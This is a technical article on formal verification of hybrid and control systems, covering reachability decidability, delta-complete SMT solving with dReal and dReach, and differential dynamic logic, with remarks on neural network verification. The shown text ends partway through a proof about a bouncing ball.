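# Symbolic and numerical verification of hybrid and control systems, and what their history suggests for neural network verification

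## The two verification problems and what a verdict promises

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually done mostly by computer, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It aims to cover everything a system can do, while testing tries only some of it. Since the early 1990s, engineers and logicians have extended it from digital circuits and programs to hybrid systems, whose state changes continuously according to differential equations and also jumps between discrete modes. Examples include car engines with microprocessor-controlled fuel injection, flight controllers, medical devices and most robots.

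The methods fall into two families. Symbolic methods manipulate formulas such as x² + 2xy, so their conclusions can hold for every value of x and y. Numerical methods compute with particular numbers. They generally cope better with systems of many variables, as Platzer and Clarke (2007) observe in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, but they evaluate only finitely many points and introduce rounding errors. More recently, researchers have taken up a similar problem for neural networks, trying to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range. They also combine symbolic reasoning with numerical computation, and they have had less time to learn where their proofs go wrong.

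### A thermostat with two modes

A thermostat is the standard small example, and this version comes from *HyTech* (Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, 1997). Its *state* is a mode, heater on or heater off, and a temperature x. Each mode has a *flow*, the differential equation for x in that mode. With the heater on, dx/dt = 5 − x degrees per minute, and with it off, dx/dt = −x. A *jump* switches the mode. The heater can go off when x reaches 3 and on when x falls to 1. The system may stay in a mode only while that mode's *invariant* holds. Here the invariant is 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 in both modes, so the heater has to switch off before the temperature passes 3. The system starts at 2 degrees with the heater on. Researchers call a graph of modes and jumps with these conditions attached a *hybrid automaton*.

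Such models often allow more than one behavior. In the thermostat example from *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996), the heater may come on at any moment after the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must come on by the time it reaches 18. A safety proof has to hold for every switching time the model allows.

The *unsafe set* contains the states that must never occur. Suppose the heater should run for less than two-thirds of the first hour. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi add two variables to their thermostat: a clock y that counts elapsed minutes and a stopwatch z that advances only while the heater is on. The unsafe states are those with y = 60 and z ≥ 40. The *reachable set* contains every state the system can reach from its allowed starting states, and the thermostat is safe if the reachable and unsafe sets share no state. In *SMT Solving for Nonlinear Theories over the Reals*,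 Clarke writes the safety question as a logical formula whose variables are a starting state, a time t and a final state. The formula is true when the starting state is allowed, the flow leads from it to the final state in time t, and the final state is unsafe. Jumps add further clauses. If no values satisfy the formula, the system is safe.

We can work out this thermostat's behavior by hand. Heating from 1 degree to 3 takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 minutes and cooling back takes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 minutes, so the heater runs for about 39% of the time, or roughly 23 minutes in the first hour. Most systems have no such closed-form solution, and tools have to compute with sets of states.

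### How far exact computation goes

HyTech, which appeared in 1995, is the starting point for tools of this kind. It handles *linear* hybrid automata, in which linear inequalities constrain the variables' rates of change and those rates may not depend on the variables' current values. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) describes the method. Sets of states are represented as finite unions of convex polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, and one flow or one jump turns such a union into another. A tool can start from the initial states and repeatedly add everything that one flow or one jump can reach. When a round adds nothing new, the tool has the exact reachable set.

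One of their examples is a water tank. The level rises by 1 inch per second when the pump is on and falls by 2 inches per second when it is off, and every command to the pump takes 2 seconds to take effect. The monitor orders the pump off at 10 inches and on at 5. The requirement is to keep the level between 1 and 12 inches. The level peaks at 10 + 2 = 12 inches and drops no lower than 5 − 4 = 1 inch, so the monitor meets the requirement with no margin.

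HyTech can also compute which values of a design parameter keep the system safe. Henzinger poses such a problem about a railway crossing. A train signals its approach from 1,000 metres away and travels at no more than 50 metres per second. The gate takes 10 seconds to close and must be down whenever the train is within 10 metres. The train needs at least 19.8 seconds to cover the 990 metres between those points, so the gate controller has 9.8 seconds to react.

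The thermostat is not a linear hybrid automaton, because its rates depend on x. *HyTech* replaces it with a linear hybrid automaton that permits everything the original does. Between 1 and 3 degrees the heating rate 5 − x lies between 2 and 4, and the cooling rate lies between 1 and 3, so the substitute lets the temperature change at any rate within those limits. Its reachable set is an *over-approximation*: it contains the true reachable set and possibly more. With the slowest heating and the fastest cooling, the heater runs for 36 minutes in the first hour, which is under the 40-minute limit, so the real thermostat is safe. If the limit were 30 minutes, the substitute would produce a violation that never happens in the real thermostat, and the analyst would have to build a tighter substitute.

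The repetition may never end, however. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows that an algorithm can always decide reachability for *initialized rectangular automata*, in which each variable's rate stays within fixed limits, independent of the other variables, and any jump that changes those limits also resets the variable. If a class drops the resets or allows comparisons between variables that run at different rates, reachability becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every system in the class. Adding one stopwatch to a system of ordinary clocks is enough to make reachability undecidable, and the heater-time requirement above uses a stopwatch.

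Their proof uses continuous variables to simulate a two-counter machine, which has two whole-number counters and can run any program. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. Henzinger and colleagues store a counter's value u as the clock value k₁(k₂/k₁)ᵘ, where k₁ and k₂ are the two rates at which some variable can run. With rates 2 and 1, the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the clock values 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Here, adding one to the counter halves the clock value and subtracting one doubles it. The automaton reaches a chosen mode if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting.

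This encoding needs unlimited precision, which arguably no physical quantity has. Henzinger considered replacing single trajectories with bundles of nearly identical ones, but reported that the resulting theory does not differ much. It does help to bound the search and accept a declared numerical tolerance in the answer, as delta-complete solvers do.

### Why numbers alone are not enough

Collins (2011) notes that outside the narrow decidable classes, exact symbolic computation is infeasible and approximate numerical computation has to replace it. Platzer and Clarke showed a limitation of numerical computation by considering a single flow with no jumps, and an algorithm that can evaluate the flow and its derivatives of any order at any finite number of points. The algorithm only has to determine whether the flow comes within a tolerance ε of the unsafe set.

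Suppose the flow is zero everywhere, the unsafe set starts at ε, and the algorithm correctly answers "safe" after finitely many evaluations. Some polynomial matches every value and derivative the algorithm evaluated but rises to 2ε between the points it examined. The algorithm receives the same data for this polynomial, so it again answers "safe", this time wrongly. The same argument works for a larger ε or more derivatives.

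The missing ingredient is a known limit on how fast the flow can change. If the derivative never exceeds 10 and every state lies within 0.005 of a sample point, the flow at any state differs by at most 0.05 from its value at the nearest sample point. Knowing only that some limit exists does not help, since every smooth function on a closed, bounded region has one. For differential equations, the corresponding number is a Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. The effect of an initial error can grow as fast as e^(ℓt) over time t. Flowpipe tools, which enclose all trajectories over a time interval in a chain of sets, must account for that growth. Platzer and Clarke also proved that if very large derivatives are improbable, the probability that sampling gives the right answer approaches one as the samples become denser. This result is useful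 to an engineer, but it does not prove safety.

### The same question about a neural network

A neural network is a function f from an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to an output, such as a score for each possible label. The verification query is whether f(x) meets a condition P for every input x in a set X. For example, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and P might require that "stop sign" keeps the highest score. Judging by the form of the two questions, X corresponds to a hybrid system's starting states, the set of outputs f(X) to its reachable set, and the outputs that break P to its unsafe set. Each layer of the network is one step. Since a network has finitely many layers, the repetition that can run forever in a hybrid system always ends.

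Much of the work concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive and passes it on unchanged; otherwise it outputs 0. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. So once one fixes which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, and the inputs that produce this pattern of activity form a polyhedron. If linear inequalities describe X and P, then asking whether any input in that polyhedron breaks P is a matter of linear programming, optimisation under linear constraints, which algorithms can solve exactly. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns. Checking them all settles the question, so the problem is decidable. (The argument depends on ReLU's two straight pieces and doesn't carry over to smooth units such as the sigmoid.)

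With 300 units there are about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Practical tools skip most of them, but probably no method is fast on every network, because deciding whether some input breaks P is NP-complete. This means the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It is in NP because linear programming can quickly confirm a claimed violation once the pattern is given. For ReLU networks, one can show the hardness by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c".

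A 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses can be encoded as a ReLU network with one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. For each clause, one more ReLU computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c each stand for some xᵢ or, for a negated variable, 1 − xᵢ. This never exceeds 1, and on inputs of 0 and 1 it equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, so it can reach m + n/2 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays below m + n/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

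Many neural verifiers over-approximate for this reason. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its maximum for x between −1 and 1 is 1. Each unit alone outputs at most 1, so a method that treats them separately bounds the sum by 2. Linear bound propagation, which pushes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers, tracks the x that both units share and gets the exact bound of 1, but it also loses precision on larger networks.

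Platzer and Clarke did not write about neural networks, but their argument applies to testing them. Correct outputs on a finite set of inputs do not show that the network is correct on the inputs between them. A verifier also has the network's weights, which limit how sharply the output can change.

### Where a "safe" verdict can fail

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as safe is safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Over-approximation, which replaces the set of reachable states with a larger set containing it, is sound but not complete. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true one, but if it touches them, the result is inconclusive. No verifier can be both sound and complete for hybrid systems in general, because the problem is undecidable. Checking every activation pattern of a ReLU network is sound and complete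 in principle, but it can take too long.

A solver working on Clarke's formula looks for violations within n jumps, so a verdict of "safe" covers only executions with at most n jumps.

Soundness in this sense is a property of a method, but the user gets the output of a program. The *trusted base* is the code and assumptions that must be right for the verdict to be right. For a polyhedral tool, this includes the geometry library, the number format, the compiler and the model an engineer typed in. A wrong "safe" can come from the algorithm, the arithmetic used to run it, or differences between the model and the deployed system.

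The algorithm can be wrong because of a mistake in its mathematics or a bug in its code. It can also rely on an assumption that nobody has established, such as that a flow behaves as expected between sample points.

A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer, because computers usually calculate in floating point, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. In a case like the water tank, where the margin is zero, an error in the last digit can turn a violation into a pass. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) list two common defences, exact arithmetic and separate validation of the results. They judge that both sacrifice much of the power of numerical methods and are usually hard to implement. In the Flyspeck project, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, validating the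 numerical procedures was the hardest computational part and was still unfinished when Gao and his colleagues wrote. Frehse chose exact arithmetic for *PHAVer*, a successor to HyTech.

A model can differ from the system it describes even when the algorithm and the arithmetic are perfect. If the water tank's pump takes 2.1 seconds to respond instead of 2, the level falls to 0.8 inches, even though the proof about the 2-second model is still correct. Similarly, neural verifiers commonly treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every layer.

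Earlier researchers had verified an air traffic manoeuvre called a roundabout, in which two aircraft on a collision course both turn onto a circle, for flight paths that start at right angles. Platzer and Clarke allowed other approach angles and replaced the instant turns of simpler models with realistic curves. Aircraft must not come within 5 miles of each other. For every reasonable choice of parameters they tried, their program found a violation, with distances of about 0.0016 miles, or under 3 metres.

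## Delta-complete SMT solving: logic with a declared numerical error

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. The formula may join equations and inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or" and "not". Clarke's safety formula is a natural input. Exact algorithms exist for formulas built from polynomials, but their running time rises steeply with the formula's size. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sine. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can express equations over the whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general.

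In 2012 Gao and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement that numerical programs can meet. The user picks a positive number δ, and the solver may err by up to δ, but only in one direction.

### The two answers

The *delta-weakening* of a formula relaxes each comparison by δ, so that f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ and f(x) ≤ 0 becomes f(x) ≤ δ. A procedure is *delta-complete* if, given any formula whose variables all have bounded ranges, it always stops and correctly answers either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable". "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution, and "delta-satisfiable" means that the weakened formula has one.

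Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one. So if the original has a solution, the procedure has to answer "delta-satisfiable", and if the weakened formula has none, it has to answer "unsatisfiable". If only the weakened formula has a solution, either answer counts as correct. Only "unsatisfiable" is an exact statement about the original formula. In a safety check the formula describes a violation, so the tolerance can produce a false alarm but never a false "safe".

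Gao and colleagues proved that delta-complete procedures exist for any functions that a computer can approximate to any requested precision. These include polynomials, exponentials, sine and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations. On a bounded region, a program can also compute how close two inputs must be for the outputs of such a function to differ by less than a given amount. This limits how fast the function can change, and Platzer and Clarke showed that sampling proves nothing without such a limit.

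For a single equation f(x) = 0, the proof uses a grid over the region, fine enough that f differs by less than δ/4 between any point and its nearest grid point. The procedure evaluates f at every grid point with an error below δ/8 and compares the absolute value of each result with δ/2. If any is smaller than δ/2, the true value there is within 5δ/8 of zero, so the weakened formula has a solution. If none is, then |f| is at least 3δ/8 on the grid and at least δ/8 everywhere else, so f is never zero.

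The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, but a machine that guessed the right point would have to check only that one. The problem is therefore in NP for polynomials, exponentials and sine, given fixed limits on the variables' ranges and on how deeply functions nest. It is NP-complete, like the ReLU question, because "x = 0 or x = 1" can stand for a true-or-false choice and any δ below ½ keeps the two values apart. With differential equations the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and for some equations it is as hard as any problem in that class. A companion paper, *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), extends decidability to formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" in any order, as long as every variable has a bounded range.

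### Inside the solver

The grid is only used in the proof, and no practical tool visits every point. dReal, the open-source solver that grew out of this work at Carnegie Mellon University, combines a Boolean solver with *interval constraint propagation*. The Boolean solver treats each comparison as either true or false and finds a combination that would make the whole formula true. Interval constraint propagation then tests whether the chosen comparisons can all hold at once. If they cannot, the Boolean solver tries another combination, and if none remain, dReal returns "unsatisfiable".

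Interval constraint propagation works on boxes, which give each variable a range. It evaluates functions on whole ranges, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. Gao and colleagues illustrate how the solver shrinks a box with the equation x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were between 2 and 4, the left side would lie between −15 and −2, so it could not be zero. The solver can therefore cut y's range to [0, 2] in one step.

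The ends of these ranges are floating-point numbers, and the solver rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. This outward rounding keeps the solver from wrongly reporting "unsatisfiable". For example, x² − 2x + 1 ≤ 0 has exactly one solution, x = 1. If rounding raised the lower bound on the left side from 0 to slightly above 0, the solver would discard the box containing that solution and report "unsatisfiable".

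When shrinking no longer helps, the solver splits the box and works on each part. It discards a box once the computed ranges rule out a solution there. If it discards every box, this combination of comparisons cannot be satisfied. If the computed range of every function on a remaining box is narrower than δ, the solver stops and returns that box as evidence for "delta-satisfiable". Each of these ranges contains both zero and the function's true values on the box, so the true values are within δ of zero.

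The loop is delta-complete if shrinking never enlarges a box, never discards a solution and never keeps a box whose computed range excludes zero. Gao and colleagues showed that dropping any of these conditions breaks the guarantee. For x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], a shrinking step that violates the third condition could keep only the point x = 1, where the left side equals 2, and the loop could then report that point as a near-solution.

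The 2012 version stopped when the box was small. Its proof inferred that the function is within δ of zero from the fact that the computed range contains zero, which is invalid if the computed range is much wider than the function's true range. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013), Gao, Kong and Clarke based the stopping rule on the computed range instead and required that range to narrow as boxes shrink. They credit Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle with pointing out technical difficulties that this requirement avoids. The weakness affected only "delta-satisfiable" answers, because an "unsatisfiable" answer is correct as long as the solver never discards a solution.

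### A formula that just misses having a solution

The formula x² − 2x + 1.001 ≤ 0 has no solution for x between 0 and 3, because the left side equals (x − 1)² + 0.001, which has a minimum of 0.001 at x = 1. With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula is (x − 1)² ≤ 0.009, which holds for x between about 0.905 and 1.095, so a delta-complete solver can correctly answer either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable". With δ = 0.0001, the weakened formula has no solution either, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable".

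A simple solver can work by only discarding or halving boxes. On a box [a, b], it bounds x² by [a², b²] and 2x by [2a, 2b], so the left side lies in [a² − 2b + 1.001, b² − 2a + 1.001]. It quickly discards boxes far from 1. For example, after two halvings, the lower bound on [2.25, 3] is about 0.06, so the solver drops that box. It takes longer around x = 1.

| Halvings | Box containing x = 1 | Computed range of the left side |
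|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 3] | [−4.999, 10.001] |
| 2 | [0.75, 1.5] | [−1.437, 1.751] |
| 11 | [0.99902, 1.00049] | [−0.0019, 0.0039] |
| 13 | [0.99976, 1.00012] | [0.00027, 0.0017] |

After 11 halvings, the true values on the box differ from 0.001 by about a millionth, but the computed range is about 0.006 wide because the solver treats the x in x² and the x in 2x as if they could vary separately. A neural verifier bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by 2 for the same reason. With δ = 0.01, the range is narrow enough for the solver to stop and return "delta-satisfiable". With δ = 0.0001, it keeps splitting. At 13 halvings, the lower bound on every remaining box is above zero, so it discards them all and returns "unsatisfiable".

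If the user types (x − 1)² + 0.001 ≤ 0 instead, the computed range on [0, 3] is [0.001, 4.001], and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for either δ without splitting the interval. So the same delta-complete solver can give different answers to equivalent formulas.

A user who wants an exact answer can lower δ and try again. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) describes a solver that automates this. It starts at δ = 1, halves δ after each "delta-satisfiable", and keeps the facts it has already derived, since they do not depend on δ. Within a single check, it also favors "unsatisfiable" when both verdicts are allowed. For the formula above, ten halvings bring δ to 1/1024, which is below 0.001, so only "unsatisfiable" remains. On some other formulas the halving never ends, because the exact problem is undecidable.

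### From a hybrid system to a formula

dReach is a companion program that translates a hybrid system into formulas for dReal. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, define the translation. The user sets a maximum number of jumps and a maximum time in each mode. For every stretch between jumps, the formula has variables for the starting state, the final state and the duration, plus Boolean variables that record the current mode.

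The thermostat's temperature x changes at 5 − x degrees per minute with the heater on and at −x with it off. It starts at 2 degrees with the heater on. We ask whether it can switch off at 3 degrees and then cool to 1, with neither phase lasting more than half a minute. The formula is true if, for some times t₀ and t₁ of at most 0.5 minutes, heating takes the temperature from 2 to 3 in t₀ and cooling takes it from 3 to 1 in t₁.

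Gao, Kong and Clarke treat each differential equation as a constraint linking the start, the duration and the end. Given ranges for two of these, the solver narrows the third. Heating from 2 degrees for up to half a minute gives final temperatures between 2 and 3.18. Since the phase has to end at 3, the solver narrows the heating time t₀ to about 0.41 minutes. Cooling from 3 degrees for up to half a minute reaches only 1.82, so a final temperature of 1 is impossible and the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver could also work backwards and find that a room that cools to 1 degree in at most half a minute started no higher than 1.65. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and dReal gets these ranges from CAPD, a software library that computes bounds guaranteed to contain the solution.

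A mode's invariant has to hold at every time between 0 and t₀, so the formula also needs a universal quantifier over time. When several trajectories can leave the same state, the right condition is that at least one of them stays within the invariant throughout. Gao, Kong and colleagues conjecture that no formula quantifying only over numbers can express this in general. Their encoding requires all the trajectories to stay within the invariant, and they assume that at each moment either all states reachable from the same starting state satisfy it or none do.

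The substitute thermostat, which heats at any rate between 2 and 4 degrees per minute, breaks that assumption. Starting from 1 degree, the fastest trajectory passes the 3-degree limit after half a minute, so the encoding would rule out any longer heating phase, although heating at the slowest rate takes a full minute. By our arithmetic, the formula would then allow about 26 minutes of heating in an hour, while the substitute can reach 36. Under a 30-minute limit, even a perfect solver would return a false "safe".

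### What the benchmarks measured

Both papers tested the tools on the same desktop computer, on models that include atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), a prostate cancer treatment, an electronic oscillator and a quadcopter. These are some of the results, with δ = 0.001 for the heart model and 0.01 for the others:

| Model | Jumps | 2013 time | 2014 time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
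| Heart, 8 modes | 7 | 698.86 s | 10.48 s | Delta-satisfiable |
| Heart, 8 modes | 23 | 4,528.13 s | 135.29 s | Delta-satisfiable |
| Heart, 8 modes | 55 | 19,989.59 s | not reported | Delta-satisfiable |
| Oscillator | 11 | 7.75 s | 0.97 s | Unsatisfiable |
| Quadcopter | 3 | not reported | 13.76 s | Delta-satisfiable |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 0.57 s | 39.20 s | Delta-satisfiable |

The 55-jump formula has 280 differential equations and 616 variables, and took about five and a half hours to solve. These totals count repeated copies of a model with four state variables, with five equations for each of 56 phases. The solving times in the two papers are hard to compare because their formulas for the same model differ in size. The heart model was solved far faster in 2014, while the bouncing ball took about 70 times longer.

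Most of the large runs found a trajectory rather than proving that none existed. Across the two papers' full tables, 27 of 37 runs returned "delta-satisfiable", and the ten "unsatisfiable" answers each took under nine seconds. For the heart model, Gao, Kong and Clarke report that experimental simulation data confirmed the solver's trajectory, which is good evidence that it was not an artefact of δ. But finding one trajectory can be much easier than excluding all of them, so we can infer little from these times about how far safety proofs scale.

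Gao, Kong and colleagues also give a system of three equations, with no jumps, on which dReach did not finish in reasonable time because CAPD's enclosures grew too large. Flow\*, a flowpipe tool, encloses the system's trajectories tightly and efficiently. The researchers point out that any program for computing reachable sets could replace CAPD.

### Wider classes of formula

Some design problems require formulas in which "there exists" is followed by "for all". One example is finding a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory and so proves that a system is stable. This requires coefficients such that, for all states, the function has the required properties. *Delta‑Decision Procedures for Exists‑Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives a delta-complete procedure for such formulas. It combines interval constraint propagation, numerical optimisation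 and a search for counterexamples, which are states where candidate coefficients violate the condition.

Numerical error is more dangerous here, because a false counterexample would rule out good coefficients and could make the procedure wrongly return "unsatisfiable" for the whole problem. The procedure therefore has to control the errors of the inner search. Kong and colleagues tested it on global optimisation and on finding Lyapunov functions. Researchers have since used dReal to check neural network Lyapunov functions.

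Rivera, Bhusal and colleagues extended dReal to handle integrals of user-specified functions in *Checking δ-Satisfiability of Reals with Integrals* (2025), and their tool is called ∫dReal. Integrals appear in questions about probability, for example, because the chance that a noisy measurement falls within a range is the integral of its density over that range.

Sometimes "delta-satisfiable" is the answer the user wants. *Finding Photonics Circuits via δ-weakening SMT* (2025) uses dReal to search for designs of optical circuits. In some cases dReal returned a region of approximate solutions when standard solvers found no exact solution, and in others it returned a region much faster. The paper records timeouts and crashes as "unknown". The definition of delta-completeness rules out this outcome, but users still have to plan for it.

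### The robustness defence and its limits

Gao and colleagues argue that a false alarm within δ is useful. If a tiny change to a system would make it unsafe, an engineer should hardly trust it, since real machines never match their models exactly. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)*, go further and write that the method "turns numerical errors into stronger verification results". The water tank supports them. Its level peaks at exactly 12 inches, so "the level exceeds 12" has no solution, but "the level exceeds 12 − δ" has one for every positive δ. An alarm would be fair, because a pump that responds slightly late really does break the limits. (VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also allows a small tolerance when it judges counterexamples.)

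However, δ perturbs the formula, not the physical system, as Gao, Kong and colleagues note. Multiplying both sides of x² − 2x + 1.001 ≤ 0 by 100 doesn't change its solutions, but it raises the minimum of the left side from 0.001 to 0.1, so with δ = 0.01 only "unsatisfiable" remains correct. Whether a violation counts as "within a tiny perturbation" therefore depends on units and on how the formula is written. In a hybrid system, the weakening also applies separately to every flow and jump. A trajectory with 20 bounces may need dozens of small corrections, which no single disturbance to the real ball would produce.

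False alarms are hardest to avoid where a true statement holds with no margin, such as at an equilibrium, where the system stays at rest. Take dx/dt = −x with the Lyapunov function x², which changes at the rate −2x². To prove that the function decreases wherever x ≠ 0, we ask the solver for a nonzero x with −2x² ≥ 0. None exists, but the weakened condition −2x² ≥ −δ holds whenever |x| ≤ √(δ/2), so for δ = 0.001 any nonzero x within about 0.022 of the equilibrium can trigger an alarm. A smaller δ shrinks that region but never removes it. The system is not fragile in practice, because a small constant disturbance would only shift its resting point slightly.

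The usual remedy is to exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For |x| ≥ 0.1 the rate is at most −0.02, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable" for any δ below 0.02, but the proof does not cover |x| < 0.1. *SOVER* (2026), a system that uses dReal to check whether a rewritten optimisation problem is equivalent to the original, has the same difficulty at the boundary between allowed and forbidden points. It searches only for violations that exceed a margin larger than δ, and treats "delta-satisfiable" as a candidate counterexample or as inconclusive.

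The defence does not help mathematicians, who need a theorem to be true and are not working with a physical system that could be fragile. Gao and colleagues accept this and advise trying smaller values of δ.

An "unsatisfiable" answer from dReach holds only up to the chosen number of jumps and time in each mode. A user who can find the right set of states can get past these limits by asking the solver for a counterexample to any of three claims: that the set contains every starting state, that no step leaves it, and that it contains no unsafe state. If no counterexample exists, the system is safe after any number of steps.

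Running time is a further obstacle, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In the one-variable example, about 60 boxes around x = 1 remained until the last halving. A ten-variable problem that needed 60 intervals along each variable would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ boxes. Shrinking avoids much of this work in practice, but users cannot know in advance how much.

The solver also has to be correct. dReal takes its Boolean search from one existing package, its interval reasoning from another and its differential equation enclosures from CAPD, and a mistake in any of them could produce a false "unsatisfiable". *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) reduces the amount of code that must be trusted by turning the solver's steps into a logical proof that a separate program checks. A run of splitting and discarding boxes already has the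 form of a proof by cases. For the formula above, a checker would confirm that the final boxes cover [0, 3] and that the lower bound on each one is positive, which takes a few multiplications per box. It would not matter how the solver found the boxes. When a step relies on an enclosure from CAPD, the checker has to confirm the enclosure too, which is much more work.

They applied the method to many of the nonlinear inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) proposes certifying control designs with such proofs, which an interactive theorem prover would check.

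Such a proof covers only the formula that the solver received. The dReal website illustrates dReach with an example in which a ball dropped from about 8.72 metres can still reach 0.45 metres after five bounces. In the model file shown there, drag is 0.1 times the square of the speed and the ball keeps 95% of its speed at each bounce, but the formula printed below it sets drag to 0.45 times the speed and has the ball keep 90%.

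## Theorem proving: safety proofs for all time and all parameters

A dReach user can get past the limit on jumps by supplying a suitable set of states that no step leaves. Theorem provers for hybrid systems work mainly with such sets, called *invariants*. (An invariant in this sense is a property that somebody proves, whereas a mode's invariant, like the thermostat's 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, is a condition the model imposes.) The prover keeps speeds, delays and other parameters as symbols, so one proof can cover all their values and unlimited time, but a person often has to find the invariant and guide the proof.

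### Hybrid programs and the box modality

André Platzer developed *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, to state and prove properties of hybrid systems. It describes a system as a program instead of a graph of modes. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds these *hybrid programs* from six kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
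| ?Q | Continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| x' = f(x) & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

One of his examples is a ball with height x and velocity v that bounces straight up and down under gravity g:

({x' = v, v' = −g & x ≥ 0}; (?x = 0; v := −cv ∪ ?x ≠ 0))∗

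The ball flies for some time without passing through the floor. If it is then on the floor, its velocity reverses and shrinks by a factor c between 0 and 1. Otherwise nothing changes. Then the cycle repeats. Since the flight may stop at any moment, every state the ball passes through is the end state of some run of this program.

The *box modality* [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. A safety claim has the form A → [α]P, where A describes the starting states. The claim that a ball starting at height H always stays between 0 and H needs further assumptions, as Platzer points out, because the ball could, for example, start with an upward velocity. He assumes v = 0, g > 0 and, to simplify the algebra, c = 1.

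The axioms of dL reduce a claim about a program to claims about its parts. For example, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P ∧ [β]P, and [x := e]P is equivalent to P with e in place of x. This kind of reduction is not enough for loops and differential equations.

### Differentiating instead of solving

A *differential invariant* is a property that one proves by examining derivatives, without solving the equation. Take a point that circles the origin according to x' = y, y' = −x. We want to prove that if it starts within distance r of the origin, it stays there:

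x² + y² ≤ r² → [x' = y, y' = −x] x² + y² ≤ r²

By the chain rule, x² + y² changes at the rate 2xx' + 2yy'. Replacing x' by y and y' by −x gives 2xy − 2yx = 0. The radius r is constant, so r² also changes at the rate 0. The differential invariant rule requires the left side of the inequality to grow no faster than the right side. Here that condition is 0 ≤ 0, which is true in every state, so the proof is complete.

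The rule is sound because of the mean value theorem. If x² + y² − r² were larger at a later time than at the start, its derivative would be positive at some time in between.

This proof covers every radius and all future time. A numerical run needs a starting position and an end time, and it introduces errors that the proof avoids. Euler's method, which follows the current direction for a short time h and then recomputes it, multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²) at each step. With h = 0.01, the computed point is about 5% outside the circle after 1,000 steps, although the true point never leaves it. A sound numerical tool would bound this error, but its verdict would cover only the starting set and time span the user chose. The user of such a tool does not, however, have to come up with x² + y².

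The rule would be unsound if it let us assume the property while checking its derivative, as we do in ordinary induction. For example, x² ≤ 0 does not persist under x' = 1. The derivative of x² is 2x, but if we could assume x² ≤ 0, then x would be 0, the derivative would be 0, and the rule would wrongly prove that x² ≤ 0 persists.

Some true properties also fail the simple test. When the thermostat's heater is off, the temperature follows x' = −x, and a positive temperature stays positive. But the derivative of x is negative, so the rule does not apply to x > 0 directly. The proof adds a variable y with y' = y/2, starting at a value for which xy² = 1. The derivative of xy² is −xy² + 2xy(y/2) = 0, so xy² stays equal to 1, which is possible only if x is positive. Platzer calls this technique a *differential ghost*. Adding y is sound because y has a solution for as long as x does. Another technique,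 the *differential cut*, proves one property and then uses it as an assumption in proving the next.

Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan proved that dL can prove every true invariant expressed with polynomials and disprove every false one. This does not make hybrid systems decidable, because a safety proof may need an invariant that polynomials cannot express.

### A complete proof about a loop

To prove A → [α∗]P, the user picks a property J and shows that A implies J, that one run of α preserves J, and that J implies P. For the bouncing ball, J is

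2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0

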